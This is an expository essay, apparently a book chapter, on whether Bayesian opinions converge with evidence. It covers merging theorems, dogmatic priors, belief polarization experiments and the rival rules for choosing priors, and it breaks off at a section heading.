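Scientific agreement concerns many people at once. *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012; first published by Schervish and Seidenfeld in 1990) extends the merging theorem from two opinions to a whole set of them. Its aim is to strengthen Savage's results in defence of personal probability.

If a community holds only finitely many opinions, and all of them give probability zero to the same events, every pair merges, so the largest disagreement in the community shrinks to zero. This is still true if other members, even infinitely many, hold weighted averages of these opinions. After any record, such a member's predictions are still a weighted average of the predictions from the original opinions, with the weights updated by Bayes' theorem, so no two of these members can disagree about an event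 by more than the two most extreme original opinions do.

An infinite community that is not built in this way needs some limit on how much its opinions vary. One such limit is that, for any distance chosen in advance, the community has a finite set of opinions such that every other opinion is within that distance of at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a community compact if it also includes its own limiting cases. As long as its members still give probability zero to the same events, the same number of observations is enough for the whole community. After that many, each member thinks it very probable that their opinion will be within the chosen tolerance of any particular other member's.

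Among people whose prior is Beta(a, b) with a and b between 1 and 50, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 0.667 to 0.714 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, and from 0.697 to 0.701 after 7,000 heads in 10,000. The whole group converges together because a and b are capped at 50. Without the cap, any two members' predictions would still converge, but after any number of tosses some members would have barely moved from their priors. For example, someone who starts from Beta(5000, 5000) gives heads a probability of 0.518 after 700 heads in 1,000, the same probability Martin gave after 7 in 10.

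Savage drew the same distinction in his 1959 lecture. He thought that "such 'objectivity' as we enjoy in practice" comes from the tendency of diverse opinions to converge under the weight of evidence. But he emphasized that the convergence is not uniform, so a wide range of opinions can remain open even after weighty evidence. Fisher had argued that if large samples make the prior unimportant, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage thought this was a mistake. A thousand tosses are enough to bring Flora and Tess close to agreement because neither of them began with a prior equivalent to ten thousand imaginary tosses.

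## When posterior opinions stay apart

Dora also watches the bent coin. Every coin she has studied landed heads between 40% and 60% of the time in the long run, so she spreads her prior evenly over that range and gives no weight to values outside it. Before the first toss, she and Flora, whose prior is flat from 0 to 1, both give heads a probability of 0.5. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, Dora's probability for heads is 0.524 and Flora's is 0.667. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probabilities are 0.598 and 0.700. Both updated correctly on the same record, but their probabilities will stay about 0.1 apart if the frequency of heads stays at 70%.

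### Dogmatic priors

A prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Inside Dora's range the multiplier θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ is greatest at 0.6, the end nearest to 0.7, so her weight concentrates there and her predictions approach 0.6 without passing it. She has to attribute the extra heads to chance, although a coin with θ = 0.6 would produce 700 or more heads in 1,000 tosses only about once in 30 billion tries. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) describes how people with such priors attribute any frequency their model excludes to sampling variation, however large the sample. The paper calls this unappealing.

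In the extreme case, a person who is certain that θ = 0.5 never changes their opinion, as de Finetti knew in 1928. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) state in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that a person tossing a coin with a given θ will eventually find that value if and only if their prior gives positive weight to every interval around it.

The subjectivist can point out that a small change to Dora's initial opinion would have prevented the disagreement. If she had reserved a weight of 0.001 for a flat opinion like Flora's, then after 700 heads in 1,000 that opinion would have outweighed the rest of her prior by millions to one, and she would now predict 0.700. But this is advice about judgement. Dora's prices are coherent, so on de Finetti's view nobody can say she has made an error, and the claim that posterior opinions come to agree has to exclude her.

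### Priors that take too long

A prior can give weight to every interval and still take too long to bring agreement in practice. The person who started from Beta(5000, 5000) gave heads a probability of 0.518 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. If 70% of tosses keep landing heads, their prediction after n tosses falls short of 0.7 by 2,000/(10,000 + n), so it comes within 0.01 only after 190,000 tosses. That is more than half the total number made by the 48 people in the coin-tossing experiment. At this frequency, anyone who starts from a symmetrical Beta prior needs 19 real tosses for every imaginary toss in the prior to come that close.

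Limiting the number of imaginary tosses a prior can represent would keep such people out of a group, but requiring a minimum prior weight on every reasonable region of values works for priors of any shape. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, considered a set of Bayesians who all meet the same minimum. They proved that the Bayesians' posteriors all concentrate together around the observed frequencies, and gave sharp bounds on how closely.

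Suppose every member of a group gives a prior probability of at least 0.001 to the range of θ from 0.69 to 0.71, and the coin lands heads 2,100 times in 3,000. Any θ in that range makes the record at least ten million times as probable as any θ outside the range from 0.65 to 0.75. Each member's prior probability for the values outside the wider range is at most 1,000 times their prior probability for the narrower range, so everyone in the group now gives those outside values a probability below 0.0001, whatever else they believed. Someone with a Beta(5000, 5000) prior isn't in the group, because their prior probability for the range from 0.69 to 0.71 has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point.

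Subjectivists can reasonably ask someone with such a firm opinion where the firmness came from. If it came from watching ten thousand real tosses, that person can share the record, and Flora will then move most of the way to their opinion. If the firmness has no basis, others may decline to wait for agreement.

### Agreement about the next toss only

Rhea believes that the long-run frequency of heads must be a fraction, such as 1/2, 2/3 or 7/10, and that simpler fractions are more likely. She gives half her prior probability to fractions with denominator 2, a quarter to those with denominator 3, an eighth to those with denominator 4 and so on, dividing each share equally among the fractions with that denominator. Flora's prior gives all fractions together a probability of zero, because it is smooth and there are only countably many fractions.

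After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Rhea's probability for heads is 0.674, because 2/3 still fits the data fairly well and she favored it from the start. After 7,000 heads in 10,000, hers is 0.701 and Flora's is 0.700. Their probabilities for the next toss, and for the next ten, are converging. But Rhea still gives probability 1 to the long-run frequency being a fraction, while Flora gives it probability 0, and no number of tosses will change that.

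Predictions weakly merge when people come to agree about the next toss, or any fixed number of tosses, but not necessarily about the whole endless future. By a theorem in Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 paper, a person's prior finds the true θ, whatever it is, exactly when everybody else, whatever their own prior, is certain that their predictions will weakly merge with that person's. Flora's prior meets this condition, so Rhea and Dora are both certain of weak merging with her. Flora is not certain of weak merging with Dora, because she gives a probability of only 0.2 to a long-run frequency between 0.4 and 0.6, and outside that range she expects Dora to get stuck.

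De Finetti should be content with weak merging, because Rhea and Flora will soon agree on the price of any bet that can be settled. For the coin, weak merging requires only that their priors give positive probability to every interval of values for the chance of heads.

Agreement of posterior opinions depends on both people thinking the order of observations is irrelevant. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* considers opinions about sequences in general and concludes that even weak merging typically fails. It calls for substantive restrictions on beliefs, drawn from experiments on how people behave, because rationality alone doesn't supply them. Exchangeability is also a substantive restriction, though de Finetti based it on judgement rather than experiments.

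### Evidence that drives people apart

Evidence can fail to bring people's opinions together, and it can also push them apart. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) argue against the idea that rational people who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements.

One of their examples has two experts on an election with four candidates, two from each party. The experts give the candidates these chances of winning:

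| | Candidate 1 (party X) | Candidate 2 (party X) | Candidate 3 (party Y) | Candidate 4 (party Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives party X a 5/12 probability of winning and the second gives it 7/12. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert reasonably lowers his probability to 1/3, because party X has picked the candidate he thinks weaker, and the second reasonably raises hers to 2/3, because it has picked the one she thinks stronger.

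Evidence can even make people disagree about a claim they had agreed on. In a version of another of their examples, Anna thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a sealed envelope contains the word "heads" (otherwise it contains "tails"), while Ben thinks the probability is 0.9. Before the toss of a coin that both consider fair, they agree that the probability of the toss matching the envelope is 0.5. If the coin lands heads, Anna's probability of a match falls to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.9. If it lands tails, these two probabilities are swapped, so they disagree just as much.

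Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence pushes two people in opposite directions about a hypothesis exactly when one thinks the evidence more probable if the hypothesis is true and the other thinks it more probable if the hypothesis is false. This cannot happen to Anna and Ben when they weigh θ = 0.7 against θ = 0.5, because both multiply their odds by 1.4 for each head.

More evidence can end this sort of split, for instance when someone opens the envelope. But Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information linking several issues can polarize people on all of them at once and leave them that way. Suppose Anna gives probability 0.7 to "the first coin favours heads" and 0.6 to "the second coin favours heads", Ben gives them 0.3 and 0.4, and both treat the two questions as independent. They then learn that one press bent both coins in the same direction. Anna's probability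 for each statement becomes 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 0.778, and Ben's becomes 0.222, so they are further apart on both questions. Danenberg also finds that notions of polarization that require more than divergence on each separate issue are inconsistent with Bayesian updating.

Even with unlimited evidence, two people's opinions may stay apart. Blackwell and Dubins proved that opinions merge if neither person gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Nielsen and Stewart require this only for finite records of evidence. They split the first person's opinion into two parts. One part, with weight δ, gives probability zero to everything the second person rules out. The other part gives probability 1 to something the second person rules out. The first person must then give probability δ to merging and probability 1 − δ to the largest disagreement growing to 1, its maximum. This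 leaves no probability for an outcome in between, such as a stable gap of 0.6.

The second outcome can have very different practical effects. In the previous section, Otto gave probability 0.001 to the tosses alternating for ever, and Flora gave this zero. If they do alternate, Flora will keep giving heads a probability of 0.5 on each next toss, while Otto will be almost certain of the result and will win money from her. If the long-run frequency is exactly one half, as Vera thought possible, she and Flora will never agree on whether it is, but they will agree on the price of every ticket.

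Nielsen and Stewart consider requiring people not to rule out what others allow, and ask whose opinions would set the standard. When there are as many possibilities as endless sequences of tosses, everyone has to give probability zero to something, and no single opinion allows everything that others could allow. They also discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that shared zeros help to define a scientific community. If so, the opinions of a community's members merge by definition, and the theorem no longer explains why scientists agree. That seems right to me as a point about explanation, but a subjectivist can manage without fully shared zeros, because many differences over what gets probability zero do not prevent weak merging.

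### Disagreement about what the data mean

Anna and Ben now want to know which of two workshops bent the coin. Anna gives workshop A a probability of 1/3 and Ben gives it 2/3. Anna thinks A's coins land heads 70% of the time and B's 30%, while Ben thinks the figures are 71% and 29%, all give or take a quarter of a percentage point. If they were sure of these figures, a long record of tosses would convince both that the same workshop bent the coin. But each allows a probability of 0.001 that the workshop makes no difference and the frequency could be anything.

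That small doubt is the subject of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, and this example follows their simplest case. Suppose the coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time:

| Record | Anna's probability for workshop A | Ben's probability for workshop A |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
| 7,000 in 10,000 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 70,000 in 100,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.67 |

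They agree almost perfectly for thousands of tosses, until there are enough to distinguish 70% from 71%. Ben then sees that the coin doesn't behave as he thought A's coins do, concludes that he knows nothing about these workshops, and goes back to his prior. Anna, whose figure was right, stays certain. If the frequency had settled at 71%, Ben would have stayed certain and Anna would have gone back to 1/3. Whatever the frequency, their opinions end up at least 1/3 apart.

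Beforehand, each is almost certain that he or she will find out which workshop it was and that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people are sure what the data mean, there is a nearby model like this one, in which arbitrarily small doubts leave a lasting disagreement. In the paper's main example, whether small doubts have this effect depends on how quickly a person's probability falls off for frequencies further from the expected one. Agreement breaks down if the probability falls off slowly, like a power of the distance, and survives if it falls off as fast as a normal curve.

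Doubts about the reliability of evidence are reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. In *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, Suen (2025) shows that disagreement can similarly last when people are unsure, and disagree, about how biased a public source of information is.

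A subjectivist can reply that Anna and Ben still agree about the coin. Both give the next toss a probability of 0.700, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that predictions of future frequencies merge in their model. But de Finetti can't dismiss Anna and Ben's disagreement as he dismissed questions about the exact value of θ, because they can settle it by phoning the workshop. In the economists' applications, people disagree about a fact such as a share's future dividend, which matters more to them than the signals they use to predict it.

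### Infinitely many outcomes

When the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a coin or an ordinary die, a prior that gives weight to every region leads to the truth. This guarantee fails when the number of possible outcomes is infinite, as with a "die" that has a face for every positive whole number.

Suppose each roll is the number of tosses that a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads needs to produce its first head. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of this true distribution, but showed that the posterior converges with probability 1 to the distribution for a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads. A person with this prior sees the number 1 come up on about a quarter of the rolls, yet becomes ever more certain that its probability is 3/4.

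A "neighbourhood" here compares distributions only on finitely many faces, so a distribution can be close to the truth and still be badly wrong about high numbers. For example, a candidate might match the truth closely on the numbers 1 to 10 but make every higher number a billion billion times too rare. Higher numbers come up on about 5.6% of rolls, so over many rolls the candidate's likelihood relative to the truth falls by an average factor of nearly 10 per roll. For the badly wrong 3/4 distribution, the factor is only 9. If a prior surrounds the truth with near misses that treat high numbers this badly or worse, and leaves out the truth itself, the posterior will favour the 3/4 distribution.

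Freedman later proved that, for most combinations of a prior and a true distribution on the infinite die, in a topological sense of "most", the posterior does not converge to the truth. Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually objected that nobody would ever use the 1963 prior. They answered with examples using priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one example, a Bayesian estimates a length from measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetrical distribution. For one three-peaked distribution of errors, the estimate never converges. With a large sample, it is about equally likely to be near a value that is too high or near one that is too low by the same amount. The average of the measurements would converge to the right length.

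Subjectivists have a strong reply in a theorem of Joseph Doob, which implies that each person gives probability zero to the set of possible truths for which their own posterior would fail to converge to the truth. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, accepted that this is completely satisfactory if the truth is drawn at random from a known distribution. It is less satisfactory if the truth is fixed and the statistician chose the prior for convenience.

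Diaconis, a subjectivist, and Freedman, a former classical Bayesian, found a better argument against the subjectivist. Their theorem on weak merging shows that if one person's prior would fail to lead them to some possible truths, then there is someone with another prior who is not certain that the two will ever agree. This is a problem for anyone who explains the objectivity of science by agreement, though not for someone who cares only about their own opinion. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with very many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data", however much data there is.

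Diaconis and Freedman don't think the case is hopeless, because some families of priors always lead to the true probabilities of the infinite die. One family works like breaking a stick of length 1. The length of a random piece becomes the probability of face 1, the length of a random piece of what remains becomes the probability of face 2, and so on. Any prior is close to one of these, so a person can keep their opinions about the first thousand faces and use stick-breaking for the rest. They also recommend inventing data, working out the posterior, and asking whether one would accept it.

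### Without countable additivity

De Finetti rejected countable additivity, which Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes. Nielsen and Stewart's result about merging or total disagreement also assumes it, but their election and envelope examples do not. So a strict follower of de Finetti can accept these examples of opinions drifting apart, but cannot rely on the standard guarantee that opinions come together.

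Without countable additivity, two such followers could both use Flora's prices for every finite run of tosses, while one is certain that the frequency of heads will settle down and the other is certain that it never will. Any finite record is compatible with both views, so no finite set of bets could show either of them to be wrong, and no record would bring their opinions closer.

But the loss affects only events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. The urn proof of de Finetti's theorem used probabilities of finite runs, and every prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. Flora's prediction of 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 tosses is therefore the same under either axiom, and so is the gap between her prediction and Martin's.

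The bounds in Diaconis and Freedman's 1990 paper are also safe, because they hold for every sequence of results, with no exceptional set of probability zero, and so don't depend on what "with probability 1" means. De Finetti can therefore keep a modest version of the claim about agreement. It covers people who bet on a limited number of future results from a coin or an ordinary die, think the order irrelevant, and all give some minimum weight to every region. It doesn't cover Dora, the infinite die or the workshop. For the people it does cover, a statistician can work out in advance how many tosses will be enough to bring their opinions close together.

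### What people do with the same evidence

Psychologists have tested whether people's opinions draw closer when they see the same evidence. The best-known experiment is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They showed 48 undergraduates, who either supported or opposed capital punishment, one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and better conducted. Lord and colleagues reported that supporters came out more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against.

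This famous result has weaknesses. Everyone saw mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group that saw other evidence, and the study relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and again found polarization in reported change on capital punishment. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* separates people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and took a side, and concludes that the first kind of movement is real but infrequent.

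Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three much larger experiments in which they randomly assigned people to different evidence.

In the first, 2,122 Americans from a nationally representative sample saw graphs about gun control, or nothing, in the weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The graphs hardly affected their views on specific policies. But among people who had favoured stricter laws, 93% of those who saw no graphs still did, compared with about 85% of those who saw graphs suggesting that such laws don't work.

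In the second, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, watched videos about the minimum wage. Watching two videos in favour of a rise, rather than one on each side, increased the minimum wage people wanted by $0.60 among those who had opposed a rise, $1.51 among moderates and $1.40 among supporters. Watching two videos against a rise lowered the figure in all three groups.

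The third experiment updated the 1979 design. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the number of participants as 686 and corrects several other small errors, none of which changes a conclusion. Each person read two reports on capital punishment, which could be favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects had the sign the evidence would suggest. Guess and Coppock note that averages can hide a few individuals who moved the other way.

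They were asking whether people move the wrong way. De Finetti's claim is about whether the gap closes, and their estimates for the third experiment give an idea of that too. Participants rated their belief that capital punishment reduces crime from 1 to 7:

| Reports read | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finding that it raises crime | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One on each side | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
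| Two finding that it reduces crime | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The gap is a little smaller when both reports support the same side, but still more than two points. On the minimum wage, the gap between supporters and opponents was about $5.10 after one video on each side, $3.80 after two against a rise and $6.00 after two in favour, so people who move in the same direction need not get closer.

That is roughly what a Bayesian would expect from two short reports and firm priors. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments and found that information moved people's opinions in its own direction, by small and similar amounts, and that the changes lasted. If everybody moves a small and similar distance, disagreements last a long time. None of these experiments gave people evidence comparable to a thousand tosses of one coin, so they can't show where opinions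 would end up.

*Confronting Core Issues* reports a newer experiment on when arguments push people's opinions in the opposite direction. Researchers asked people which political issues mattered most to them, then had GPT-3, a language model, write arguments against each person's position. Attitudes polarized only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

Polarization need not be irrational, since people may reasonably disagree about how far to trust a study. Jern's *Bayesian Belief Polarization* reports simulations in which polarization is fairly common among Bayesian learners. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, also thinks the causes are largely rational, but argues that the standard theory cannot fully explain them. People sort themselves into like-minded groups, and their opinions then drift in predictable directions. A standard Bayesian cannot expect new evidence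 to move her opinion in a particular direction on average.

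## Who chooses the prior, and how?

After reading two short reports on capital punishment, supporters and opponents were still more than two points apart on a seven-point scale. Statisticians often have equally little evidence, and then their conclusions depend heavily on their prior opinions. Critics of the subjective theory object most strongly to this dependence.

Suppose ten patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction. A doctor who thinks the order of the patients is irrelevant wants the probability that patient 11 will have one. De Finetti proved that an opinion like hers corresponds to exactly one mixing distribution F. He did not tell her which opinion to hold, and coherence admits them all. Fortini and Petrone note that anybody who applies the theorem still has to choose a specific probability law. Statisticians recommend several priors to people with no information,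 and three of the best known give her different answers:

| Prior for θ | Probability of a "success" next, after 0 in 10 | After 7 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.083 | 0.667 |
| Jeffreys's, Beta(½, ½) | 0.045 | 0.682 |
| Haldane's, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | 0.700 |

An insurer who pays $10,000 for each serious reaction would need $833 to cover patient 11 on the first prior, $455 on the second and nothing on the third. (Haldane's prior is "improper": its weights add up to infinity. After 0 in 10 they still do, so the 0 in the table is a limit.)

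The objection applies to more than these three priors, because any number from 0 to 1 is a coherent answer for patient 11. Most of these answers would converge given a long record, but the doctor has to decide about patient 11 now. She also can't find F by introspection, because it encodes her prices for every possible record of reactions, and she has thought about a few of them at most. The critic concludes that she makes F up to start the calculation.

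### De Finetti's replies

De Finetti conceded in 1951 that the prior had always been a weak point of Bayesian methods. People doubted whether prior probabilities existed, whether anybody knew them and how anybody could justify them. He thought these doubts came from treating the prior as a mysterious objective quantity. If the prior is the doctor's own belief, he argued, it "cannot be unknown to oneself".

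That deals with an unknown prior, but less well with a vague one. The doctor may have no settled view on whether 4% or 8% is the better figure, and she has nobody else to ask. De Finetti's remedy was to find the number indirectly, and he borrowed an example from Lindley. Lindley knew a chemical engineer who was unwilling to put a probability on his process failing, so he asked how much the engineer would pay for a device that made failure impossible. The engineer laughed at $10,000, took $1,000 more seriously, and settled on $750 after some bargaining. If a failure would have cost him $50,000, that price implied a probability of about 1.5%.

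The statistician Maurice Kendall thought that people would rarely claim to have no opinion at all, but that anyone who did should give every possibility the same probability. De Finetti called this a very strange idea, because a uniform prior is as definite an opinion as any other. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the temperature does not therefore believe that it is zero degrees, and that belief would also depend on whether the scale was Celsius or Fahrenheit.

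The Victorian logician W. S. Jevons argued that a proposition containing a meaningless adjective has a probability of one half, since we know nothing about it. Keynes objected by asking whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic is as likely to be true as false. Zabell (1989) recounts this objection in a history of the rule of succession and concludes that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, and that there is no satisfactory principle we can use in place of that judgment.

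De Finetti also allowed people to test a prior by its consequences. No probability is more basic than another, so the doctor may trust her reaction to a prediction more than her reaction to a curve over θ. Suppose a man says he can foresee coin tosses. It is hard to say directly how probable his claim is, but easier to say how many correct calls in a row would make it an even bet. Each correct call doubles the odds that he is genuine rather than guessing, so an answer of ten implies a prior of about one in a thousand, and an answer of twenty implies about one in a million.

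The three priors in the table do badly on the same test when applied to an ordinary coin. Before any toss, the uniform prior gives ten heads in a row a probability of 0.091, about 93 times the probability for a coin known to be fair. Jeffreys's prior gives it 0.176. Haldane's gives it 0.5, because in the limit its holder is certain that every toss will match the first. Few people would bet on a coin using these probabilities. The same predictions look less silly for a drug reaction that might depend on some universal feature of human chemistry.

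De Finetti distinguished this kind of revision from choosing a prior to get the decision one wants, which he called incorrect and usually dishonest. The distinction is clear in principle, but in practice it depends on the honesty of the person revising the prior, since an outsider sees only that the prior changed.

His last reply was that nobody has to report a single prior. The analyst may report their own opinion, that of someone else, such as the person who has to make the decision, or a sample of different opinions that shows how far the conclusions vary with the premises. The analyst should state which it is and why. So the doctor can publish all three answers about patient 11. That is a useful and honest report of the disagreement, but she still has to decide how to treat the patient.

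### Priors fixed by a rule

Objective Bayesians think it is better to choose a prior by a rule than from personal opinion. A regulator reading a drug trial does not want to know what the investigators believed beforehand. If a rule fixes the prior, two statisticians with the same data and the same model will publish the same posterior, and neither can bias the result by adjusting their starting opinion.

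The oldest rule is to spread the weight evenly, but the answer then depends on how the problem is described. Wolpert points out in *Statistical Inference* that using a uniform prior by default means choosing a parameter for it to be uniform in. Instead of θ, the probability that one patient reacts, the doctor could work with θ², the probability that two patients both do. If she knows nothing about θ, she presumably knows nothing about θ² either. But a prior that is uniform in θ² gives θ the distribution Beta(2, 1), which raises her probability that patient 11 reacts from 0.083 to 0.154.

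The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a rule that avoids this. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can distinguish θ from values close to it. For one yes-or-no trial with result x, the logarithm of the likelihood changes with θ at the rate x/θ − (1 − x)/(1 − θ). The average square of this rate is

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

Jeffreys made the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information I(θ), which for a coin gives θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−½), or Beta(½, ½). Switching from θ to another smooth parameter η = g(θ) divides the rate of change of the log-likelihood by the slope g′(θ), and so divides the square root of the information by the size of that slope. Probability densities transform the same way, so two statisticians who apply the rule, one to θ and the other to θ², end up with the same opinion about the drug.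 *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives other standard priors from the rule, such as a flat one for an unknown location and a flat one on the logarithm of an unknown scale.

Roughly, Jeffreys's prior gives more weight to ranges of θ where it takes fewer tosses to tell nearby values apart. Telling θ = 0.01 from θ = 0.02 takes far fewer tosses than telling 0.50 from 0.51, so the prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 than to values near 0.5.

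In 1968 the physicist E. T. Jaynes asked which prior would keep its form for people whose background evidence had multiplied the odds θ/(1 − θ) by different constants. Only Haldane's prior does, because it is flat on the logarithm of the odds. Where people do know something, Jaynes recommended choosing, from the distributions that agree with it, the one with the highest entropy, a measure of spread. Given only that a die's average score is 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, this method assigns probabilities rising from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

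José Bernardo, later with James Berger, proposed "reference" priors. To minimize the prior's contribution, they choose the prior from which the data would, on average, move the posterior furthest. For a coin, this is the same as Jeffreys's prior.

### Why the rules still disagree

Each of these rules rests on a respectable principle, but they give the doctor 0.083, 0.045 and 0 for the same patient, so she now has to choose a principle instead of a prior. De Finetti expected this. He thought invariance arguments were interesting and might reasonably persuade someone to adopt a prior, but that the person would still be choosing an opinion like any other.

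Another difficulty with Jeffreys's rule is that its prior depends on when the experimenter plans to stop. Suppose Clara tosses the bent coin until the third tail, which comes on the tenth toss. The Fisher information for this plan leads to a prior proportional to θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−1), and the probability of heads on toss 11 is 7.5/10.5, or 0.714. Had she planned ten tosses and seen the same results, it would be 7.5/11, or 0.682. Somebody with an exchangeable opinion about the coin gives each sequence one probability, whatever the tosser's stopping plan, so the two priors can't both express one person's opinion about the coin. De Finetti insisted that an initial opinion must stay the same whatever problem its holder applies it to, and complained that Jeffreys sometimes forgot this.

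When there are many unknowns, a default prior that looks harmless can amount to a very strong opinion. *Reference Analysis* warns that flat priors often hide assumptions that dominate the analysis or even invalidate it. Suppose a statistician has 100 different bent coins and puts an independent flat prior on each coin's θ. Without noticing, she has become more than 99.9% sure that the average of the 100 values lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If she then tosses each coin once and gets 70 heads, she will estimate the average at 0.567 and practically rule out 0.7.

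Kass and Wasserman (1996) reviewed dozens of formal rules for choosing priors in *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*. They report that Jeffreys himself gradually stopped claiming that his priors were the unique representation of ignorance and came to regard them as conventions. They conclude that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns, though Jeffreys's rules and their variants are reasonable with large samples. This is awkward for objective Bayesians, because people most need help with the prior when samples are small.

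Statisticians have still not agreed on how to choose a prior. *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference* (2024) states that no method meets every criterion at once. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) looked for a prior to recommend to people deciding which of many possible factors belong in a model. Giving every model the same probability is less neutral than it sounds, because with 20 candidate factors it means being 96% sure that between 6 and 14 of them matter. The paper compares eight priors on eight desirable properties, such as favouring simpler models, but does not settle on one. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) works out the uniform, Jeffreys and reference priors side by side. That is a sensible response to the disagreement and close to de Finetti's advice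 to report a sample of opinions, although these priors need not be anyone's actual opinions.

A convention is still useful. If everybody in a field uses Jeffreys's prior, readers can compare results and know that no author chose the prior to suit a conclusion. This gives them uniformity of procedure, which Clara's confidence intervals also provide.

### Postulates about predictions

Another way to narrow the choice is to decide what predictions should depend on, without referring to θ. Johnson did this in Cambridge before de Finetti had published anything. According to Zabell, in 1924 he assumed that every order of the same results is equally probable, which is now called exchangeability, and that every possible set of counts is equally probable. The rule of succession for any number of categories follows from these assumptions by simple algebra.

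Johnson came to doubt the assumption about counts, and in a paper published in 1932, after his death, he replaced it with the weaker condition that Fortini and Petrone use, on which only the number of rolls and the number of sixes matter to the probability of a six. Philosophers call it the sufficientness postulate. Why does it have so much force? Suppose for simplicity that all faces are treated alike, and let f(m) be the probability of a face that has come up m times in twelve rolls. The probabilities of the six faces must add up to 1 for every possible record. Take a record, turn one of its ones into a two, and leave the other faces alone. The total must still be 1, so what the ones lose, the twos must gain:

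f(m₁) − f(m₁ − 1) = f(m₂ + 1) − f(m₂)

This holds for all sorts of m₁ and m₂, so each extra appearance of a face must add the same amount. Exchangeability then ties together the amounts for different numbers of rolls, which leads to Johnson's formula. With all faces treated alike, it is

(m + k)/(n + 6k)

for a face that has come up m times in n rolls, with k a positive constant. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the probability of a six after 4 sixes in 12 rolls from 0.278 to 0.194.

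Carnap arrived at the same family independently in the mid-twentieth century. Huttegger explains that Carnap's 1950 system fixed k at 1, a later one left it free, and his last allowed a different constant for each face. So Carnap's attempt to make prediction a branch of logic ended with a number that each person has to choose, which measures how slowly they learn.

The postulate adds no restriction for a coin, because the number of heads and the number of tosses already determine the number of tails. Someone who wants (7 + k)/(10 + 2k) for the bent coin therefore has to assume directly that predictions are a linear function of the frequency.

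For three or more outcomes, the sufficientness postulate excludes too much. Huttegger describes an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the pointer on a wheel of fortune has just stopped at 17. Many people would then think 16 and 18 a little more probable than before, since the wheel may favour that side. The postulate rules out this judgement, but a mixture of several Johnson–Carnap opinions allows it and is still exchangeable.

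Every opinion in this family also gives probability zero to a universal law, such as "this coin always lands heads". *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives an example. After 10 heads in 10 tosses, a person with a uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.5 to the next 11 tosses all being heads. Jeffreys complained that this kind of caution "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, for whom the Beta(0, 0) prior is also named, had proposed giving the universal law a prior probability of one half and spreading the rest evenly over θ. With this prior, after 10 heads the law has probability 11/12, and the next 11 tosses are all heads with probability 0.96.

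Two people who claim to start from no information and see the same ten heads can differ by 0.46 in the probability they give to winning a bet that someone could settle in a minute. Jeffreys, a leading objective Bayesian, rejected a prior because he and everyone he knew disbelieved its predictions, which is the check that de Finetti recommended.

### Sets of priors

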